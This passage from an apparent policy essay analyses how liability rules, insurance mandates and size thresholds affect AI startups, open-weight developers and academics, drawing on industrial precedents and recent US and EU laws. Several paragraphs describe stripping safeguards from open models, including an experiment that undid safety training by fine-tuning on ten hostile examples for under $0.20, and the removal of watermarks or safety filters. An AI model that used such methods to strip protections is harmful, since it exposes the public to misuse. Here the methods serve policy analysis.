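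In 1973, for example, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied sold the company raw materials and bought back the finished pesticide. Pesticide dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes occasionally stopped traffic nearby. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), the Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when the company was worth $32, and the company never paid the fine.

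Alberini and Austin compared the severity of chemical spills from 1987 to 1995 in states that held polluters strictly liable and states that held them liable only for negligence. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which made the policy look ineffective in a simple comparison. After accounting for this, they found that strict liability appeared to reduce the severity of spills. They also found signs that firms were passing risky work to smaller companies, but their data were state totals, so they could not observe individual firms doing this.

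The pattern seems to persist. *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), from the Ford School of Public Policy, describes a working paper on the transfer of low-value wells. The paper found that large oil and gas producers transfer these wells to companies with smaller portfolios and lower profits, and that the transfers are associated with greater environmental risks.

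These studies count against the simplest version of the critics' claim, because liability seems to have brought small firms into hazardous industries. But Life Sciences existed to make Allied Chemical's product, not to compete with it, and was useful to Allied partly because it had little money. An AI lab could similarly leave a dangerous application to a poorly funded partner that licensed its model. That would increase the number of AI companies without increasing competition at the frontier.

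Evidence on insurance mandates comes from a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare drillers before and after the law. Small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules afterwards, while large drillers' violations barely changed, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Risky business* (2019). Insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market.

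Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. At least in this case, the mandate favored larger firms, as critics of AI mandates would expect. But the result is harder to call a failure, since some of the small drillers had apparently stayed in business only because bankruptcy let them leave their damage to other people. Boomhower also found that some high-cost production, whose harm to society may have exceeded its benefits, stopped altogether.

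Texas insurers had drillers' safety records. AI insurers would have much less information, and a mandate can drive out the worst firms only if insurers can identify them. Insurers that can't may turn away the newest companies instead.

### When plaintiffs turn to the supplier

Victims of a bankrupt company often look for somebody richer to sue. In the 1980s Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, used a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants turned out to fragment and damage bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients and their spouses then brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont.

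DuPont supplied about five cents' worth of material for each jaw implant, and its total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. It won every implant case that went to trial, but doing so took ten years and cost more than $40 million, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019).

DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the suppliers that stayed required buyers to promise to cover the suppliers' legal losses and to prove in advance that they had the insurance and assets to do so.

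Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a simple model in which a supplier sells a material to a small, risky market and a large, safe one. The most that buyers in the risky market will pay for a unit is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With no liability, the supplier earns most by charging 0.5, and half of these buyers purchase a unit. If each unit brings an expected legal loss of 0.4, the best price rises to 0.7 and only 30 percent buy. Once the expected loss exceeds 1, no buyer will pay enough to cover it, so the supplier leaves the risky market, though it can still sell to the safe one as before.

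Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose problems could have discouraged inventors for other reasons. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so the loss of materials looks like a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in implants. The polymer suppliers' own patenting didn't decline. Using other researchers' estimates, Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the benefit of any injuries avoided.

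An AI lab whose model runs inside other companies' products is in a position similar to DuPont's. If a startup built a medical chatbot on the lab's model and the chatbot hurt more patients than the startup could compensate, the patients' lawyers would probably sue the lab too. Expecting this, the lab might charge more for medical uses, require customers to carry insurance, or refuse to serve them. A startup could therefore lose its supplier even if the liability law didn't mention startups. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the downstream firms are small.

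The comparison is imperfect because polymer makers earned a negligible share of their revenue from implants and could drop that business with little loss. A lab that sells access to its model depends much more on the companies that build with it and, unlike a polymer maker, can monitor how they use its product. It therefore seems more likely to abandon a few dangerous uses than to stop supplying startups altogether.

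Implant patenting fell among firms of every size, so the episode doesn't show that upstream liability hurts small firms more than large ones. The drop depended on whether a firm relied on a supplier that feared being sued. In AI, though, the labs make their own models, while application startups mostly rely on models made by others. A lab that stopped selling its model for medical use could still offer its own medical product if it was willing to accept the risk. Developers who give away their weights would have no sales to offset the cost of lawsuits.

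In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. A similar exemption for AI would make labs more willing to supply startups. It would also free some of the richest companies in the world from liability for their models, and leave people harmed by a startup's product with nobody to sue if the startup failed.

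Liability does not always discourage invention, despite what happened with implants. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which higher liability was associated with more research spending or more patenting on average, apparently because firms worked on safer designs. Their newer study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), followed leading medical device companies and found that lawsuits reduced new product launches, both by the companies sued and by others selling the same kind of device, but did not slow patenting.

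DuPont spent $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit, on suits that it won. Defense costs are an exception to the idea that liability weighs lightly on small firms, because a firm must pay its lawyers even when it is not at fault. The same defense would have used up four-fifths of the hypothetical startup's $50 million in assets. However, the startup would probably face fewer suits, because plaintiffs' lawyers with a weak case prefer defendants who can pay a large award. Defense costs worry small companies most in ordinary disputes, where a rival or an unhappy customer can threaten a suit just to extract a settlement.

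### Who can buy AI insurance

Until recently, a business that used AI usually had some cover by default, because standard liability policies didn't mention AI. Insurers are now removing that cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions and quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms.

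Insurers may not use the AI exclusions that regulators approve. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that three large insurers, AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American, had each asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims. Berkley's proposed wording would apply even to products that merely incorporate AI, while AIG told the Illinois regulator it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusions. The high approval rate CSIS cites is therefore a better measure of what insurers want to be able to do than of how many customers have lost cover.

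Insurers' caution is understandable. They make money by covering many risks that don't all go wrong together, but a flaw in a popular AI model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that approves a whole run of defective products, so that an insurer faces thousands of identical claims where it once would have faced one. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate how often such failures will happen.

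Specialists are starting to sell the AI coverage that general insurers won't. The reinsurer Munich Re and startups including Armilla, Corgi and Embroker offer separate AI liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, as Insurance Business reported in *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If the monitoring works, it would meet Shavell's condition that the insurer can see how careful its customer is. But monitoring a company's agents is much easier than judging whether a new frontier model could help somebody build a weapon.

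The specialist insurance market is probably more useful to an application startup than to a company training large models. A startup that sells a chatbot to dentists needs modest cover against fairly ordinary mistakes. But it has to know that it needs a separate policy, and a law firm cited by PYMNTS considers small and mid-sized businesses the most exposed because they often lack specialized cover. Ordinary liability policies usually pay the policyholder's legal fees as well as the damages it owes, so a startup that falls under an exclusion may lose cover for both.

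Even very rich labs have struggled to buy enough liability insurance. In October 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a press report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another source said the figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. The head of cyber risk at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said the insurance industry lacked enough capacity to cover model providers.

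OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money instead, possibly in a "captive," an insurer that a business owns to insure itself. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that Anthropic was also considering using investor funds. According to EconoFact, Anthropic was reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement with its own money.

A law that required every frontier developer to buy $1 billion of cover from an outside insurer might have stopped OpenAI in 2025, so it would have given the largest labs no advantage. If the law had let developers count their own assets or a captive insurer, a lab with billions in cash could have complied easily, while a smaller company trying to catch up would have found it very hard. The effect on competition could depend more on whether developers can insure themselves than on how much cover the law demands.

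### Proposals for strict liability with insurance

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for combining strict liability for advanced AI with compulsory insurance. He also wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, because even large labs can be judgment-proof if they cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose the lab with $100 billion had a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm would be $10 billion, but the lab's expected payment would be $100 million, or 1 percent of it. After a large enough disaster, there might also be no working court in which to sue. Punitive damages in the smaller cases would make the lab pay for some of that risk beforehand.

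In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) also argued that liability should be the main way of regulating AI. They criticized the European Union's draft AI Act for requirements that no developer could meet, such as error-free data, and warned that these could discourage investment. They proposed dividing liability between a model's developer and the company that deploys it, depending partly on where the harm came from. For a startup building on a lab's model, that division could matter more than how strict the law is overall.

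The main objection to compulsory insurance is that it lets underwriters decide which companies may release a model. An underwriter has good reason to refuse a risk it doesn't understand and no duty to consider what the public would lose. A startup also couldn't appeal the refusal, as it could if a regulator had turned it down.

One response is to pool insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators carry their own insurance and all contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. Shavell mentions a precedent in New Jersey, where car insurers paid into a fund for people injured by drivers who couldn't pay. A pool for AI could cover developers that no single insurer would accept. Equal contributions would add another fixed cost, so contributions based on revenue or computing power would be easier on small developers. Because members would pay for one another's accidents,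 they would want a say in who joined, but it would be unwise to let the leading labs decide whether a new competitor is safe enough to insure.

Another reply is to scale the required cover to the risk. A company whose product could do at most $20 million in damage might have to insure only that much. At a 1 percent risk, the fair premium would be $200,000, instead of $10 million under a flat $1 billion requirement. Shavell gives some support for requiring cover below the possible harm, because full cover could shut out people whose activity is worth the risk. Most application startups would benefit from scaling.

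If a small company trains a model close to the frontier, that model could do as much harm as a rich lab's. An insurance mandate that accurately reflected risk would therefore require the company to carry as much insurance as the lab, though it would have far less money to pay the premium. A legislature could let the company carry less to subsidize competition, but potential victims would then bear the uninsured part of the risk.

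## Why open-weight developers and academics face different costs

A lab that runs its model on its own servers can fix a dangerous flaw for every customer at once, or turn the model off. A developer that releases the weights can do neither. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and existing copies of the old version keep working. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that opposes a ban on open weights but concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

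The developer also can't see what people do with the model. A closed lab can notice that one customer keeps asking about nerve agents and close the account. Alibaba can't do that for a copy of its Qwen model running on someone else's computer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen. That count excludes versions people kept private.

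Some derivatives will lack the original safeguards. Labs protect closed models partly with separate filters that check requests and answers, and anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave those filters out. Removing the refusals that a developer trained into the model takes slightly more work. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20. The attack worked on Meta's open Llama 2 and on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Gomes concludes that restricting weights doesn't fix the underlying weakness. That's true, but OpenAI can inspect a customer's training examples and refuse the job, while Meta can't do this once someone has downloaded Llama.

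Releasing a model's weights also separates a developer's legal risk from its income. For a closed lab, more users bring more lawsuits but also more revenue. An open developer may earn nothing from a copy of its model and still have to defend itself when that copy hurts someone. If open models have 20 percent of usage and 4 percent of revenue, as the MIT and Georgia Tech research found, they earn about a sixth as much per unit of usage as closed models do. If legal claims rose in proportion to usage, they would take up about six times as large a share of revenue for open developers as for closed ones. This is a rough estimate, and a volunteer with few assets would never pay the full amount, though a big company like Alibaba could.

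### Duties written for hosted services

A closed lab can easily obey a law that requires developers to be able to shut down a model, because the lab owns the servers. An open-weight developer can delete only its own copies. If the law covers every copy, the developer can comply only by never releasing the weights. If it covers only the copies the developer controls, complying is easy, but other copies may keep running after the shutdown.

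Incident reporting raises a similar problem for open developers, who might first learn of an incident from news reports. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Because the deadline starts only at discovery, the duty places little burden on open developers, but the state also learns little from it. A duty to monitor all use would be far harsher, since no open developer could meet it.

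Watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated images or sound, depend on software that users can remove. Users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could switch off its watermark by deleting one line of code. To prevent this, California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, requires large providers to make licensees keep the system's marking function, and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. This could work for a provider with ten corporate licensees, but it makes little sense for a model with a million anonymous downloads. A developer that has used a permanent open-source licence may also have no right to revoke it.

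Releasing model weights does make some duties cheaper. A closed lab may have to spend heavily to protect its weights from theft, but a developer that has published its weights no longer has that expense.

### Who should pay when a modified model does harm

Suppose a company releases a model that refuses to help with hacking. A hobbyist trains the refusals out and posts the modified model, a small firm builds a security tool on it, and one of the firm's customers uses the tool to break into a hospital. The customer is to blame, but if the hospital can't find them, it will look for someone else to sue.

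Making the original developer liable gives the hospital a defendant that can probably pay damages. It also puts pressure on the company that decided to release the model and had the best opportunity to test it first. One proposal in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* is to make original developers reduce the risk from later changes, for instance by restricting what others may modify. Open developers can do little to enforce such restrictions. Gomes cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that existing methods of protecting safeguards against tampering were insufficient. For now, the only dependable way to prevent modifications is to keep the weights private.

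The hobbyist who removed the safeguard may be anonymous and probably can't pay damages, even though liability for modifiers sounds fairer because they make the change. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that modifiers are also so numerous and varied that regulating them directly could be impractical and could stifle innovation. *Policy or Community?* (2026), a study based on interviews with 19 people who build and release models on their own, found that they used responsible-AI tools mainly to protect themselves and get noticed. Such developers may respond to the threat of a lawsuit with more disclaimers but not much more testing.

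The small firm is the easiest of the three to find. It has customers and perhaps insurance, and it chose to build on a model without safeguards. Gomes assigns product liability in such cases to the deployer of the modified model. But when a criminal runs the weights at home, there is no separate deployer to hold liable, and those cases worry people most.

A court could also divide the damages. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that model developers should answer for training and release, product builders for the permissions they give a system, and users for deliberate misuse. This seems sensible, but the hospital would have to prove who controlled what, and each defendant would have to pay lawyers to dispute it. For a hobbyist or an unfunded research group, the legal fees could exceed any damages award.

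Some open-source advocates want a broader exemption because, they argue, releasing a model benefits everyone. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) compares this argument to charitable immunity, a discredited legal doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits because they did good. Choi thinks people who give away AI should still have to exercise due care. Under that standard, a developer that tested its model properly might owe no damages. But developers can't recall open weights after releasing them, so due care would presumably require more testing before release than a closed lab needs.

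### How three laws drew the line

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes caused by these models or their derivatives. Early drafts left the original developer responsible for almost any later version. The final text transferred that responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations. It also limited the original developer's shutdown duty to copies and derivatives it controlled.

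Open-source advocates still objected. Someone who spent a few hundred dollars stripping out a model's safeguards would have fallen far below the $10 million threshold, so the original developer would have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. Critics thought no company could vouch for what strangers did with its weights. Supporters answered that the bill required only reasonable care, and that removing safeguards was one of the most predictable things a stranger might do. Newsom's veto didn't settle the dispute, because his main objection was that the bill singled out the most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

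The European Union's AI Act gives open-source models a limited exemption. Their developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other general-purpose models need, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk," which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under European Commission guidance, it also doesn't apply if developers charge for the model, forbid commercial use, or allow only research use.

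Someone who modifies a model can take over its provider's duties under the act. The usual test, discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Gomes calls this a blind spot, because removing safeguards takes almost no compute. In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (2026), Zhang sees the EU's approach as a start toward holding fine-tuners responsible and finds that China's generative AI rules still lack a specific way to do so.

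The EU's new Product Liability Directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, so if a manufacturer puts a volunteer's model into a medical device and the model is defective, the manufacturer is liable, not the volunteer. Software supplied in exchange for money counts as commercial, as does most software supplied in exchange for personal data. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting, and no court has decided the question.

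The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as its manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it affects the product's risk, not on how much compute it used, so a $0.20 modification might qualify.

| Law | Who answers for a cheaply modified copy | Who answers for a heavily modified copy | Treatment of free releases |
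|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original developer, if it failed to take reasonable care | Modifier, above $10 million and 3×10²⁵ operations | No exemption |
| EU AI Act | Modifier takes on no provider duties | Modifier, above about a third of the original compute | Less paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Modifier, if the change is substantial | Modifier, if the change is substantial | Exempt outside commercial activity |

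The directive seems to fit hobbyists best, because its exemption depends on whether they are in business, not on the size of their model. It is less useful against catastrophes, since the exemption would protect a well-meaning volunteer group even if its model could do enormous damage.

### The case for charging open developers more

If developers had to pay for all the harm their models caused, open developers would probably pay more, even under a law that never mentioned openness. Suppose two models, one closed and one open, turn out to help with fraud that costs victims $1 million a month. The closed lab finds the problem after a month and blocks it, so the harm is $1 million. The open model remains in use for another two years, and the harm reaches $25 million. A rule that charged both developers the same would subsidize open release, the riskier choice.

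This argument also suggests acting before release, while a developer can still change its plans. Payments afterward are a poor substitute if the harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* favors stricter conditions for more advanced open models, and says some weights might in the future go only to verified users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would likewise make a developer's freedom to release depend on a rigorous risk assessment.

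Opponents can reply that the relevant harm is the extra harm from one more release. If fraudsters could already download an equally good model, a new one adds little. But this defense is available to every developer except the first to release a dangerous capability.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If so, a closed lab that restricts a hacking capability gives defenders perhaps half a year to repair their systems before anyone can download something similar. Rules that delayed the most capable open releases could extend that period. But defenders use open models too, and the letter Microsoft published argues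 that defenders need capabilities comparable to the attackers'.

The risk argument for mandatory tests is strong when a model gives the public an ability no earlier downloadable model had, but much weaker when a student adapts an old model to summarize Portuguese court records.

### Open does not mean small

Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and Amazon can afford any audit that Anthropic can. OpenAI and Google also have open-weight families, though they keep their most capable models closed. Exempting all open developers would therefore help some of the richest companies in the world. Ergo would not be covered by an exemption for small companies.

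Mistral, the Paris company that released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, is a better example of the developer critics worry about. It can train very large models but has much less money than the leading American labs, so it resembles the mid-sized firms that spend the largest share of payroll on compliance. The Beijing company Moonshot AI is in a similar position. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and demand for it exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity by so much that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within three days, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

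Moonshot had commercial reasons to release the weights anyway. It sells subscriptions and access to its own hosted version, and other companies can supply the computing power it lacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this has "an amplifying effect." Making Moonshot liable for K3 when it runs on other companies' servers would undermine that strategy much more than a fixed testing cost would.

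Openness brings in startups and researchers, but technology giants can also use it to entrench themselves, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2025) point out in *Unbundling AI Openness*. In July 2026 an open letter warned Washington against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition." Its 77 signatories included large companies such as AMD, Cisco and SpaceX, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. AMD sells chips that run AI models, so it gains when more companies run their own. The letter's argument about competition may still be correct.

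### What academics stand to lose

A university group can't pass compliance costs on to customers or raise money from investors to cover them. A $200,000 audit would have to come out of a grant, using money that might otherwise pay for two researchers. But few academics train models large enough for frontier rules to apply, and legislators often exempt academics anyway. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Future of Life Institute's liability bill would exempt universities.

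The rules would mostly hurt academics indirectly, by discouraging others from releasing model weights. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents a lie, or which training examples break its safeguards, usually needs the weights. A closed lab's website only lets the researcher send requests and read the answers. The lab may also change or retire the model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

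Testing closed models also requires the lab's permission, or at least its tolerance. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and other signatories asked AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend people who tested their models in good faith. They were worried about the companies' own terms of service, an obstacle that regulation could reduce. A law could require labs to give qualified researchers access, which would put some burden on the labs but help academics.

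There is little evidence that costly rules have already discouraged research, and only slightly more that they have led developers to withhold models. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about using Europeans' data for training under EU privacy law, and Meta could easily afford lawyers. The case shows that legal uncertainty can keep weights from researchers in one region, though a company in a dispute with regulators also has a reason to blame them.

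Meta's decision to launch Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, after years of releasing Llama, is harder to interpret. Legal risk is one possible explanation, but Xu and colleagues provide a commercial explanation for choices like this that applies even without the threat of a lawsuit. In their model, openness makes a developer's product easier to adapt but also helps customers switch to a rival. When customers are learning enough about the product to be worth keeping, but not enough to stay anyway, the developer does best by limiting openness and charging a high fee.

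Mistral released Large 4 even though it must comply with the AI Act. This suggests that existing European rules don't make large open releases impossible, but it doesn't show how many smaller developers gave up.

### What happens when foreign weights remain available

A rule that raises costs only for American open developers may do little to help closed American labs. If Amazon stopped releasing models because of the rule, a startup could still download Kimi, a Chinese model. Most capable open-weight models are already Chinese, according to Hedlin. The American open developer would lose users to a foreign competitor, and the closed labs would face almost as much price competition as before. The public would be little safer if the foreign model were equally dangerous.

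To change that, a government has to regulate the people who distribute, host or use foreign models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reported that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disagrees, because users get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach.

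Each side is probably right about different models. Stored at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of eighteen 80-gigabyte chips. Most people who wanted to run it would need a hosting company. A small Qwen model fits on a laptop, and a file that thousands of people have copied is very hard to remove. Rules on hosts could therefore discourage ordinary businesses from using the largest foreign models, but they wouldn't stop a well-funded criminal or anyone satisfied with a small model.

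The White House considered a rule of this kind in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a possible executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Amazon could perhaps have taken that risk, but a small hosting company probably couldn't. Officials also considered a government warning about Chinese labs and a trade blacklist. Colleagues who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all of these efforts. A government panel later approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

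Kimi K3 revived the dispute. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, and released its weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). On July 17, Dean Ball, OpenAI's newly hired head of strategic futures, praised the model but called open weights "effectively ungovernable" and argued that they discourage investment in AI. He suggested that the administration wouldn't need a ban and could instead warn of possible backdoors: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off" (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). Ball also said he might be fine with open weights at K3's level of risk.

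David Sacks replied two days later that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue," wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. According to IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, Ball then explained that he had been making a prediction, not recommending a policy, and that he supported open models until AI became too dangerous.

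Ball's post is a prediction, but it describes a real way to protect closed labs. A bank's lawyers may reject a model because its legal status is unclear, long before any court rules on it. The websites that dropped small vendors in the first weeks of the GDPR behaved similarly. According to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, 179 startups asked the administration not to block foreign models, writing that a block would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents" and act as a tax.

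The evidence about what the labs wanted is mixed. One anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months to propose banning open models. But OpenAI's Greg Brockman said on July 23 that he didn't support a ban on Chinese models, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI and Google also signed the open letter. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed by the following Tuesday, though Amazon's absence is weak evidence of its views on open weights, since it released Ergo four months later.

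K3 gave security officials less reason for alarm than the excitement over it suggested. A joint British and American evaluation found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The administration's voluntary August framework invites companies to submit closed models for government review and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chan told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models." At least under this framework, the extra work falls on closed labs that choose to take part, and Moonshot can continue as before.

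## Size thresholds, exemptions and the measured cost of AI rules

Most startups don't have to comply with the frontier AI laws that American states have passed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heavier duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act applies to many more companies, including small ones.

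### Who has to comply

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, smaller developers | Over 10²⁶ operations, revenue up to $500 million | Short transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No fine under SB 53 |
| SB 53, large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, plus a published safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
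| RAISE Act, as amended | Same two levels as SB 53 | Similar, with faster incident reports and a fee for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No revenue test; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the line, also risk assessment, incident reports and security | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
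| EU AI Act, relief for smaller firms | Under 750 employees and €150 million in revenue | Simpler documents and lighter quality management for high-risk systems | Lower caps |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Reasonable care, safety tests, ability to shut down, yearly audit | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent |

Descriptions of New York's RAISE Act written in 2025 are out of date. The legislature has since adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

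Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model using just over 10²⁶ operations would have to publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or risk assessments, and the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. The New York State Senate's text also limits its main penalties to large developers. Duties this light seem unlikely to drive a company out of the market.

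A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems to fall outside both laws, because they cover only developers that have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves.

The revenue test leaves out funding, though, so a new lab that had raised $5 billion but sold nothing would count as small under both laws, however dangerous its model. Affiliates' revenue does count, so a startup that Google controlled would be large, but one in which Google held only a minority stake, without control, would not.

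The state laws may not stay this light. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California's governor told state agencies in September 2026 to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. One choice California faces as it implements SB 53 is which companies to include, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*.

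A developer's size matters less in Europe. European Commission guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, images or video. That threshold is a thousandth of California's, although the heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ operations. The rules on these models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

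The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. A three-person startup that sells such software will have to manage risks, check its data, keep records and run a quality management system (documented procedures for building and checking products).

The EU eased these duties in a regulation published in its Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the trade group ACT, some relief once limited to small and medium-sized firms now extends to "small mid-caps," which have fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. The relief includes simpler documentation, more proportionate quality management, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials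 of new products) and tailored penalty caps, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It reaches some of the mid-sized firms at the top of the inverted U in compliance costs.

The penalty caps are much lower for small firms. For most violations of the high-risk rules, a big company's maximum fine is 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small firm's maximum is whichever is lower, so a firm with €10 million in revenue would risk at most €300,000.

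The EU also postponed the high-risk duties. Parliament approved a timetable that moved them to December 2, 2027 for areas such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Hyperight's *EU's "Digital Omnibus" Passes*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has mostly gained time. The delay helps startups that are short of cash, but they will still face most of the same compliance costs later.

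### What the cost estimates measure

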